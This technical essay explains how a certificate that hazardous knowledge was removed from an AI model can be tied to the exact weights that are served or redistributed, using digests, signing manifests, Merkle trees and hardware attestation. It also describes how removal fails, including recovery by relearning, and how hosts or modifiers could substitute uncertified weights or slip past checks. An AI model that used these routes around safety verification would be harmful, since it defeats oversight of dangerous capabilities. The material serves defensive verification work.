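# Tying a knowledge-removal certificate to the AI models that are served and derived

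## What a removal certificate covers and where it can lose its object

A removal certificate is a signed statement in which an auditor reports having failed to recover certain knowledge from one named version of an AI model, and lists the tests used. The knowledge is usually hazardous, such as laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. The public is unlikely to take a developer's word that it has removed such knowledge, so the developer brings in an outside auditor. The auditor examines a set of files, but people later use the model through a company's servers or as a modified copy that someone else has put online. The certificate applies to what they use only if someone can trace it back to the files the auditor examined.

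### Weights, checkpoints and stored knowledge

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction using its weights, which are numbers learned during training. A training program feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can answer questions about chemistry or French history, though nobody entered those facts directly. Developers save the weights at intervals. A checkpoint is one saved copy of the weights plus the files needed to run the model, including a configuration file that describes its structure.

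A developer can look up a document in a training dataset and delete it, as in a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that after training, there is no way to cleanly find and delete what the document contributed to a checkpoint's weights. The developer must either change the data and train again, or change the weights indirectly and test the result.

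### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering removes hazardous documents from the data before a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models without the biology knowledge they used as a proxy for bioweapons expertise. They had a language model extract a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than nine in ten training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and passed without further checks. A small text classifier could then read the rest and discard any it scored as hazardous, using less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training data. The resulting 6.9-billion-weight models scored at chance on the biology test when it rated each candidate answer separately, and the team saw no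 loss on unrelated subjects. Filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that already exists, so the developer has to train a new one from scratch.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) defines unlearning as modifying a finished model so that it behaves as if it never saw the data in question, and says developers attempt it because retraining is expensive. Typically, the developer assembles a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which the model should still handle well, then trains the model further with opposite aims for the two. Some methods directly lower the probability of the unwanted answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) classifies others as manipulating internal representations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and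 colleagues used as a comparison, is one of these. It trains small add-on weights so that text from the forget set produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while text from the retain set produces the same activity as before. The original model still holds the knowledge and may well stay on the developer's disks.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that are now both called "unlearning": removing the effect of training data from the weights, and suppressing certain content in the model's output. Most unlearning methods for generative models aim for suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, grades the results by depth, and its two shallowest levels both fall short of deletion. At the shallowest, where the survey places most gradient-based methods, the model no longer gives the answers under ordinary prompting,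 but the knowledge may persist in the weights. At the next level, the knowledge is weaker inside the model, but partial recovery is still possible.

A tester who only sends questions and reads replies cannot tell these levels apart. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues for audits with access to the weights because models can pass such behavioural checks while information about the erased data remains inside them. Further training on a small amount of data can reveal the difference by bringing suppressed knowledge back, a process known as relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and relearning easily restores those directions.

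Even thorough removal may not stop a model from producing the removed information. Bogen and colleagues point out that if a developer strips a phone number from the training data and retrains, the model may still produce that number from what it has learned about other numbers. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An auditor can therefore attest to what tests show about the knowledge in the weights, but has no basis for promises about the same model with a search tool attached.

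### Who certifies removal today

Researchers on unlearning already use the word "certified", for something else. Their certificate is a mathematical proof that an unlearned model lies close to the model that retraining without the deleted data would have produced. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, write the condition in the form

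‖θ̃ − θᴿ‖ ≤ τ

where θ̃ stands for the weights up for release, θᴿ for the weights after exact retraining, and τ for a tolerance that the developer fixes in advance. Most methods with such a guarantee need a convex loss (roughly, an error surface with a single valley), as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes, and large language models do not have one. The same paper estimated ε, a measure of how easily an observer can tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the data. Its lower bounds on ε were very small for methods with a proof and often exceeded 50 for methods without. The main demonstration by Zhao and colleagues accordingly concerns a small regression layer on top of a frozen language model, and leaves the language model itself alone.

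Such a proof would also not show the auditor that the hazardous knowledge is gone. It would show that the model is close to one retrained without a particular set of documents, but the retrained model may have learned the same facts from other documents. One rule from this work still applies. Zhao and colleagues treat a certificate as covering the exact artifact released, so any repair or re-encoding that changes the artifact requires a new certification.

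As of October 2026, no regulator or auditing firm appears to issue certificates for the removal of knowledge. The nearest official scheme is in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set rules for who may audit AI. Auditors will have to register from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organizations, will need a state designation, and the criteria for it are due by 1 May 2027. Developers do not have to commission an audit. The audits that fall under the registration rule assess internal controls and processes necessary for compliance with state law, and neither Mondaq's account nor the official digest of SB 813 mentions knowledge removal. Earlier drafts of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813*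 (2026) also shows, would have let private bodies certify the safety of individual models and later decertify them. That provision would have come closer to a removal certificate, but it is missing from the final digest.

Compliance practitioners are not yet convinced by unlearning either. Writing about personal data in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota judges unlearning not yet reliable or verifiable enough to be the basis for compliance.

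### One certified model and its copies

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and stores each weight in 16 bits (two bytes), so the checkpoint is about 16 GB. The model turns out to explain hazardous virology in detail. Retraining on filtered data would mean another pass over 15 trillion tokens, so the developer instead uses unlearning to remove the knowledge from the existing model. An auditor with access to the weights tries to recover the knowledge, fails, and signs a certificate for the resulting checkpoint. The developer then offers the model through an endpoint, the network address at which a hosted model answers requests, and publishes the weights for anyone to download.

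The host is whoever runs the endpoint. Here that is the developer, though a cloud company could also download the weights and serve them. A user sends text to the endpoint and gets text back, and nothing in the reply reliably identifies the files that produced it. The host might be running the certified checkpoint, a compressed version that costs less to run, or the original model, either by mistake after a botched update or deliberately for customers who complained about weaker biology answers. Answering some or all requests with a model other than the one named is called substitution, and the certificate gives the user no way to detect it.

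The published weights raise a separate difficulty because other people, the downstream modifiers, make new models from the checkpoint. They generally announce these models. In the invented case, there are four such derivatives.

One modifier quantizes the model, which means storing or computing its weights with fewer bits, in this case 4 instead of 16. The file shrinks to a little over 4 GB, and most weights change slightly. Another fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller collection of text, such as customer-service transcripts. Fine-tuning can alter every weight, or it can leave them all unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software loads alongside the main ones. A third merges the model with another of the same structure, for instance by averaging each pair of corresponding weights, and the other model may never have gone through any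 removal. The last derivative comes from distillation, in which a new and often smaller model with its own weights, the student, is trained on the certified model's outputs.

None of these four is the checkpoint that the auditor examined, regardless of how its publisher describes it. A publisher's signature does not solve this problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that a signature on a quantized file proves who made the file, but not whether it is faithful to its source.

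### Same bytes and same knowledge

Anyone with a stored copy of the model can determine whether its files are the ones the auditor examined. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string, called a digest, which changes if any byte of the file changes. If the auditor writes the digests of the certified files into the certificate, anyone with a copy can compute its digests and compare them. When they match, the auditor's finding applies in full to that copy. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key, shows who vouched for the digests in the certificate. Adapters are harder to cover because they change the model that runs without changing the certified files, so the digests still match.

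An auditor can conclude much less from a mismatch than from a match. Correcting a typing error in a configuration file changes the file's digest but not the weights. A quantized or fine-tuned model may or may not still lack the hazardous knowledge that was missing from its parent. Someone has to test it, and the result depends on the test. WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, is a standard choice. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. An auditor who relied on the raw score could conclude that a model has knowledge it lacks. The team therefore cut the biology test to 868 questions, removing those that other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone.

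Errors in the opposite direction are more dangerous for a certificate. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen measures of forgetting on models that handle both images and text. It scored how well each measure separated models trained with the target knowledge from matched models trained without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on classification questions scored 0.604, and accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions scored 0.626. A statistical test scored 0.991, but it compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the material. In the invented case, building that reference model would require the training run that the developer chose unlearning to avoid.

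A model can also score low on hazardous questions because it has become worse at everything. One method in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent, trains a model to do worse on the forget set. It scored 0.774 for forgetting, above the 0.696 of a model that had never seen the material, but its score for general usefulness fell from 0.421 to 0.066. The models were small and the targets were personal profiles, so the figures may not transfer to weapons-related knowledge in a larger system, but the same problem applies there. A badly quantized copy of the certified model could fail every virology question because it fails at everything, and a better 4-bit version of the same weights might then answer them.

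## Naming the certified files with digests and signatures

If a removal certificate names only "Model X, version 2", the developer can later use that label for different files, and the certificate will still appear to apply. Including a digest of the files prevents this. Computing a digest is more complicated for a model than for a single document because a checkpoint is a folder, and several of its files affect the model's answers even though they contain no weights.

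### From a folder of files to one digest

In the invented case, the developer has split the 16 GB of weights into four files. Publishers routinely divide large models into such pieces, known as shards, partly because of limits on file size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, recommended pieces of around 20 GB and accepted no single file above 50 GB. The folder also holds four small text files. The auditor gets from this folder to a line in the certificate in six steps:

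1. Collect every file that affects what the model does. These are the weight shards, the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template, the default sampling settings and any program code that comes with the model.
2. Compute the digest of each file with a named hash function, such as SHA-256.
3. Write the manifest, which lists each file's path next to its digest.
4. Sign the manifest.
5. Record the signature in a public append-only log, where anyone can read the entries and nobody can quietly remove or alter one.
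6. Compute the digest of the manifest itself and print it in the certificate, along with the name of the hash function and the rules for laying out the manifest.

The manifest for the invented model could contain the first two columns of this table. The digests are made up and cut from 64 characters to 8.

| File | Digest | What the file does |
|---|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | 5d0e71c2 | Arranges a conversation into the text the model reads |
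| config.json | 9a41f3b8 | Describes the model's structure |
| generation_config.json | c7702e1d | Sets how randomly the model picks each token by default |
| model-00001-of-00004.safetensors | 3be81f60 | First quarter of the weights |
| model-00002-of-00004.safetensors | e19c0a57 | Second quarter |
| model-00003-of-00004.safetensors | 704db2ce | Third quarter |
| model-00004-of-00004.safetensors | 18f6935a | Last quarter |
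| tokenizer.json | b25a8e04 | Splits text into tokens |

The small files belong in the manifest because they can change the auditor's result. A chat template, for example, can insert an instruction at the start of every conversation. If the developer's template includes an instruction to decline virology questions, some of the refusals the auditor sees come from the template. Anyone who later swaps that file will get different behaviour from the same weights.

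A small change to the input of a hash function produces an unrelated digest. The SHA-256 digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one character in the chat template therefore changes the digest on the first line of the manifest completely, along with the digest of the manifest itself. The other seven lines stay the same, so a reader can compare the two manifests to see which file differs.

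The auditor could also sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix files from different signed versions, and every signature would still be valid. A customer might combine the certified weights with last year's template, a pair that nobody tested. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed manifest covering the whole collection for a similar reason. It also recommends converting the manifest to a canonical form (a fixed order and layout) before signing, since the same eight lines in another order would produce a different digest.

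CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as they have produced it, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. For a removal certificate, the relevant copy is the one the auditor tested, so the auditor should compute the digests from that copy rather than accept a list from the developer.

### Merkle trees

A manifest works well for eight files. It becomes clumsy when someone wants to check a small part of a very large model, or wants a single short value that covers thousands of parts. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing digests together in pairs until only one is left. For the four weight shards it looks like this, where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one digest follows directly after the other:

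```
root = H(P ‖ Q)
├── P = H(A ‖ B)
│   ├── A = H(shard 1)
│   └── B = H(shard 2)
└── Q = H(C ‖ D)
    ├── C = H(shard 3)
    └── D = H(shard 4)
```

The digests A to D are the leaves, and the one at the top is the root. Changing one byte of shard 3 changes C, which changes Q, which changes the root. A, B, D and P stay the same.

Someone who has only shard 3 and a trusted copy of the root can check the shard. They compute C from the shard, combine it with D to get Q, combine P with Q to get a root, and compare it with the trusted copy. They need only two extra digests, D and P, and neither has to come from a trusted source, because a false value would lead to the wrong root. The number of extra digests grows by one each time the number of leaves doubles, so a tree with a million leaves needs about 20. Practical schemes also add one prefix to files and another to pairs of digests before hashing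 them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a file.

A hash tree allows a model to be checked piece by piece. For instance, a server can verify each block of a disk against the tree's root digest as it reads the block. An auditor can print the root digest in the certificate instead of the manifest's digest if the certificate also states how the tree was built.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

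An auditor can use an existing file format for this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs a project for signing and verifying models of any size and type. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the project's first stable release on 4 April 2025. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format as a standard that other software can implement.

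The format uses a single signature file, separate from the model. The file contains a manifest, which is a list of paths and digests. An envelope wraps the manifest and holds the signature over that list. A bundle wraps the envelope and adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. CoSAI prefers a separate file because embedding signatures in the models would mean adapting an ever-growing number of model formats.

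The signer can use a bare key pair, a key backed by a digital certificate, or "keyless" signing, which uses a key that the signer never has to store. The digital certificate states who owns the key and has nothing to do with knowledge removal. It can be self-signed or come from the company's own authority. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes keyless signing. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore, a public signing service, issues a digital certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and digital certificate then go into Sigstore's transparency log. The signer publishes a proof that the log contains the entry, so verifiers can still check the signature after the digital certificate has expired.

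Keyless signing suits an auditor because it automatically creates the log entry needed for the fifth step. With the other kinds of key, as Red Hat explains, the bundle holds only the public key or a chain of digital certificates, so the auditor has to arrange a log entry separately. The log also helps expose misuse. If a rogue employee at the audit firm signs a certificate for a model nobody tested, the entry is public, but someone has to look for it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the project's software documentation, tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

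To verify a model, the user supplies the folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The software checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. In Red Hat's demonstration on an IBM model, verification succeeded on the original folder, then failed after the tester deleted config.json.

Anyone who relies on the tool for a certificate should repeat that small experiment. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line scripts reported success even when verification had failed, until version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files in the folder that are not in the manifest. With that option on, someone could add an adapter to the certified folder and verification would still pass. The same release made signatures record which files the signer had left out, and a verifier can skip those files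 automatically. A reader of the certificate should check that list, because if a chat template is on it, someone could change the template and verification would still pass.

### Adoption up to 2026

NVIDIA was an early user. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, an online store of models and software, since March 2025. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the open-source verifier. The company illustrates its "signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows which files NVIDIA published, but a user still needs a digest from Meta to check whether they match Meta's original.

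IBM began signing its open Granite models at version 4.0, signing all of that version's checkpoints on Hugging Face. By mid-2026, the instructions in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* covered models up to Granite 4.2. They tell users to first make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files, and then check for one particular IBM signing identity. The identity matters because anyone can produce a valid signature on any folder, so a verifier who does not specify the expected signer learns only that someone signed it.

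Other efforts are at an earlier stage. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's data science platform, which automatically signed each model at upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Red Hat's packaged version of the signing tool, *Model Transparency*, is labeled "Tech Preview". The original package was still classified as alpha software in its October 2025 release, six months after the project declared version 1.0 stable. An auditor can use the format today but can't assume that a given developer uses it.

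### What the signature proves

CoSAI bases its advice on what it calls the claimant model. A person or organization signs a claim about an AI model, and the reader decides whether to trust the signer. The signature establishes who made the claim and which bytes it concerns. If the claim proves false, the signer cannot plausibly deny having made it, and readers can stop trusting that signer.

The paper distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this digest), provenance (someone made this model by a stated process from stated inputs) and properties (such as a score on a test). The removal certificate contains a property claim, and its signature can be valid even if the audit was careless. CoSAI likewise says that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

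The developer and the auditor can sign separately. The developer's signature identifies the files it released, and the auditor's attaches the test results to the same files. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a public discussion within the signing project, ralphbean proposes linking such statements by having every attestation about a model name the model's root hash as its subject. A removal certificate in this form could move with the model between platforms, and the auditor could publish it without the developer's permission.

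A signature on stored files doesn't show what a server is running. CoSAI recommends checking the signature again immediately before loading the model from disk into memory, which protects a host against altered files. But the host runs this check on its own machine, where users of the endpoint can't see it.

### Why names and version labels are not enough

On Hugging Face, a model's address is the publisher's account name followed by the model's name, and many programs fetch models by this address alone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, showed that an address can come to refer to someone else's model. After an organization deletes its account, a stranger can register the account name and upload a different model under the old address. Programs that fetch the model by that address will then receive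 the stranger's files.

A change of ownership can make the problem harder to notice. After a publisher transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the publisher later deletes the old account and someone else registers its name, the redirect stops and the old address leads to whatever that person has uploaded. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in the model catalogues of Google and Microsoft and in thousands of open-source projects. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

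In the invented case, suppose another company buys the developer, moves the certified model to its own account and deletes the old account. If the certificate identifies the model only by its old address, it will seem to cover anything a stranger puts there. The developer can also upload a new version, or the original model by mistake, to the same address. A version label such as "2.1" offers no more protection, because the publisher decides which files it refers to.

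Saraf and Balassiano recommend version pinning, which means requesting one specific revision of a model. Hugging Face stores models in repositories that use Git, a system for tracking changes to files, and Git gives each saved revision an identifier computed from its contents. A program that requests a revision by its identifier does not automatically move to a newer version, and a stranger who re-registers the name can't easily supply different files under that identifier.

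Pinning downloads to a Git commit is good practice, but the commit identifier is a poor substitute for a manifest digest in the certificate. Git computes the identifier from the commit's author, date and message as well as its files, so identical files in a second repository normally have a different identifier. The identifier also covers everything in the repository, including the description page. Downloaders who use it usually rely on the platform to return the right files, but a manifest lets them check files from any source.

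### When the digest changes but the weights do not

A digest check also rejects files that differ only in packaging. Suppose a cloud company downloads the certified model and combines its four shards into two larger ones. Every weight is the same, but neither of the new files matches the manifest. The same thing happens when someone converts the weights to a file format their software can read.

These changes would matter less if the auditor hashed the weights instead of the files that contain them. A model's weights are grouped into blocks called tensors, such as the grid of numbers that one layer multiplies its input by. Each tensor has a name and a shape, and its numbers don't depend on which file contains it. The table compares hashing files with hashing weights.

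| Change to the certified model | Digests per file | Digests per tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Four weight shards become two | Weight files no longer match | All match |
| New file format, same names, layout and number type | Weight files no longer match | All match |
| 16-bit weights stored in 32 bits with the same values | Weight files no longer match | None match |
| One weight changes | One file no longer matches | One tensor no longer matches |
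| Someone edits the chat template | One file no longer matches | All match |

The main weakness of tensor digests, shown in the last row, is that they don't cover the template, the tokenizer or the sampling settings, so the certificate still needs digests for those files. The auditor also has to hash each tensor's name, shape and number type along with its values, because the same bytes can represent a grid with two rows and three columns or one with three rows and two columns, and a model that uses the wrong one will compute something else. Tool support is also limited. Sigstore's documentation mentions tensors as parts that a manifest could list, but version 1.1.1 can hash only files and pieces of files.

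*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a way to hash a model's tensors. It is one person's draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is due to expire on 2 October 2026. For small models, Sharif would join all weight tensors in a canonical order and compute one digest. For large models, Sharif would hash each layer separately and combine the results in a Merkle tree. The draft does not define the canonical order, so two people could follow it and get different digests for the same model. The weight digest also leaves out the tokenizer and the chat template.

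A second remedy is to agree on a single canonical format for the weights. The auditor and every later verifier would convert the model to that format, with a fixed tensor order, fixed names and one number type, then hash the result. Such a format could accept the 32-bit copy in the table, because converting it back to 16 bits would restore the original bytes. However, conversion can also erase differences between models. For example, bfloat16 and float16 are both common 16-bit number types, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of values with less precision, so converting from bfloat16 to float16 can turn very small weights into zero. If the canonical format used float16, two models that differ only in such weights could end up with the same digest.

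The third remedy is a signed conversion record, which keeps the original digest and adds a statement about the new files. In CoSAI's terms, it is a provenance claim that someone applied a given process to a model with one digest and obtained a model with another. Sharif includes such a record for quantized files, listing the digests before and after, the conversion tool and the tool's digest. Anyone with both copies can check a lossless conversion without trusting the signer, either by loading the files and comparing every number or by repeating the conversion with the same tool. The direct comparison doesn't work for quantized files because their values have changed.

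Auditors will probably find it most practical to print the manifest digest in the certificate and attach a list of tensor digests. The manifest identifies the folder that the auditor tested, and the tensor list lets a host show that a re-sharded copy has the same weights. If the number type or tensor layout has changed, the host can provide a signed conversion record, which the auditor should accept only after repeating the conversion. The auditor can leave a description page out of the manifest so that fixing a typo there doesn't require any of this, as long as the certificate lists the omission.

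### Digests for files and addresses for services

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already provides a place to record a model's digest. Companies that sign it fill in the *Model Documentation Form* for each covered model. In the "Model authenticity" field, they provide evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, for example "a secure hash if binaries are distributed", or the endpoint's web address if the model is a service.

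For published weights, this field could hold the same manifest digest as the removal certificate, so that an authority could compare the two. For a hosted model, the address in the form would still be correct even if the developer replaced the certified checkpoint with the original model.

The field also applies only "where available", and the *Model Documentation Form* reserves it for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which receive it on request. Companies that build on the model receive other parts of the form, but not this field. In a separate field, "Model dependencies", the maker of a modified model lists the names and versions of the models it came from, but not their digests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but free and open-source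 models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The invented 8-billion-weight model would probably be exempt if its licence qualifies.

Sharif tries to connect the digest to the service. In his draft, the host signs a deployment record that pairs the digest of the deployed weights with a public key. The server signs each answer with the matching secret key and includes the weight digest, so a customer can compare it with the one in the certificate. A dishonest host could still sign a record that names the certified weights, load other weights, and sign the answers from those weights with the same key. The draft leaves room in the deployment record for evidence from the processor.

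## Attesting with trusted hardware which weights are loaded

The weakness of Sharif's deployment record is that the host signs a statement about its own server and can lie in it. With remote attestation, the processor instead signs a report on the software the machine started with, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip and the host can't read. A customer can check the report remotely before sending any text.

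A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. By design, even the machine's administrators can't read or alter its memory. Early enclaves had room for one small program. Newer processors from Intel and AMD can isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's recent GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic, can protect their own memory in a similar way.

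### The four steps of remote attestation

Suppose the developer in the invented case runs its endpoint inside an enclave. Before the first request, the customer's software and the server go through four steps:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a digest of each piece of software before running it, from the firmware to the kernel (the core of the operating system). It records these measurements in protected registers.
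2. The customer's software sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report with that number and the measurements.
3. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.
4. It takes a public key from the report and encrypts the request with it. The matching secret key exists only inside the enclave.

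A register is too small for a list of digests, so the hardware folds each new digest into the old value:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component))

The final value depends on every component and on their order. Software that runs later can add to the record but can't remove anything from it. The random number prevents the host from reusing a report from when the machine ran something else. The key in the last step prevents the host from obtaining a genuine report from one machine and sending the customer's text to another.

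Someone also has to supply the expected values for the third step. *Remote Attestation*, the AI company Cohere's documentation for its Model Vault Encrypted service, shows one way to do this. Cohere publishes the approved measurements in signed releases. It also publishes the source code so that outsiders can rebuild the software and confirm that it produces those measurements. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side checks the report. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks it and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes. The GPU provides separate evidence about its firmware and driver, and the customer's program refuses to connect if any check fails.

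### Weights arrive after the measurement

All of this concerns start-up, but the program that runs the model reads the weights from disk later, when the enclave is running. In the invented case, the basic report would therefore be identical whether the disk held the certified checkpoint or the original model with its virology knowledge intact.

The developer could build the weights into the software image that the hardware measures, but would then need a separate image for every model. The developer could also check a signature on the files just before loading them, as CoSAI recommends. This doesn't protect against an untrusted host, which controls the disk and could swap the contents between the check and the read.

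The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) describes Modelwrap, which includes both the digest of the weights and the code that enforces it in the attested start-up state. Modelwrap downloads a model at one exact Hugging Face revision, checks the files against the platform's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them with a 32-byte root digest.

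When Tinfoil starts an enclave, it puts the root digest on the kernel command line, a string of settings that the kernel reads at startup. The hardware measures that string along with the kernel, so the signed report covers the root digest before the machine reads any weights.

A Linux kernel component called dm-verity enforces this. Each time the model-running program reads a block, dm-verity hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the attested value. If they differ, the program gets an error instead of data. The program needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use its standard open-source version. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013.

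Anyone can run Modelwrap on a public model and compare root digests. The owner of secret weights can build the image privately, and customers can then confirm, without seeing the weights, that they get the same model every time. For a removal certificate, customers also need to know that this is the model the auditor tested. They can't check this by comparing the root digest with the manifest digest, because the manifest digest covers a list of files and the root digest covers a disk image with a particular layout. The auditor should run Modelwrap on the certified files and also print the root digest and the tool's version in the certificate. This works for secret weights too, because the auditor has had access to them.

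### Modelwrap's costs and the gap after loading

The available figures for Modelwrap come from its vendor, Tinfoil. It reports that the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, which is consistent with storing a 32-byte digest for every 4,096-byte block, or 1/128 of the data. For the hypothetical 16 GB model, that is roughly 125 MB. Preparing an image took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554 GB model.

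An operator would notice the checks when the model loads. Tinfoil found that reading all the files from cold on fast disks took about 80% longer with the checks. It expects to recover some of this with Linux 6.19, which it says improves such reads by roughly 35%. A server usually loads its model once, at startup, so users of a running endpoint wouldn't see the delay.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them. Until the next restart, they are only as safe as the GPU's isolation and the attested software.

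The weights can also change on their way from the disk to the GPU. Some programs that run models can quantize weights as they load them, or attach an adapter, if the operator sets the right option. The disk image would then pass every check even though the model that answered was not the certified one. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized it when auditing WhatsApp's enclave design.

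Her remedy is to measure every setting that affects the model's behaviour, including feature flags, environment variables and command-line options. Tinfoil does part of this with a configuration file. The measured command line fixes the file's contents, and a small program enforces them at start-up. Someone checking a removal certificate should read that file for quantization options, adapters and extra instructions given to the model.

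### Evidence about software and evidence about weights

Most companies that run models in enclaves want to keep users' data or their own weights secret, so they have to show which software handles the secrets. A removal certificate also requires evidence of which weights are loaded. Several well-known designs don't provide this evidence, at least as their makers describe them.

Cohere's evidence covers the firmware, the kernel, the program that runs the model, the rules on which software packages may start, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The weights are not listed, so the evidence would cover them only if the measured software itself contained their digest and refused to load any others. Because the code is open, a customer could look for such a check. Every answer comes with an attestation certificate, so customers can keep checking the software for as long as they use the service.

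*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out a reference design that deliberately leaves the weights out of the attestation. The program in the enclave is a general loader, meant to be "agnostic to the model architecture and weights". The model's owner encrypts the stored weights. The loader sends its attestation to a key service, which checks it and releases the decryption key.

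This protects the owner against theft, since only the approved loader can decrypt the weights. It gives a customer little protection against the owner, who could supply the certified checkpoint one day and the original model the next. The loader's measurements would be the same on both days. The loader could close this gap by hashing whatever it decrypts and including the digest in a fresh report. This would be a fairly small addition, and the loader would still work with any model.

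It is less clear whether Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute attest to which weights are loaded. Gloria Z, who reviews both companies' designs alongside those of WhatsApp and Tinfoil, describes their goal as proving that the company can't see user data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with Apple's because outsiders can rebuild and inspect the attested environment. Neither source establishes that Apple's or Google's evidence includes a digest of the weights, and a promise of privacy doesn't require one. An auditor should treat both companies' attestations as evidence only about software unless the company can provide a measured value that identifies the weights.

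### Running the audit inside an enclave

Matching digests show that the service uses the files named in the certificate. The customer still has to trust that the auditor ran the tests on those files and got the stated result. *Attestable Audits* reduces the need for that trust by running the evaluation in an enclave as well.

After checking a fresh enclave's attestation, the developer encrypts its model and uploads it to the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions. Neither has to show its material to the other, so the developer can't train the model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. It then issues an attestation that ties the result to the digests of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes that attestation in a transparency log.

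When the developer later offers the model as a service, a second enclave fetches that attestation from the log. It hashes the model it has received and stops if the digest differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a new attestation over

H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

where M is the model, p the user's prompt, x the answer and R the audit result. A user can keep this as evidence that a model with a given audit result produced a given answer. If the answer turns out to contain a virology protocol that the auditor reported as removed, the user can take it to a regulator. The same mechanism catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version after an update.

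Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the invented model, and quantized it to 4 bits to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic content. On general knowledge, the enclave version answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU.

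| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
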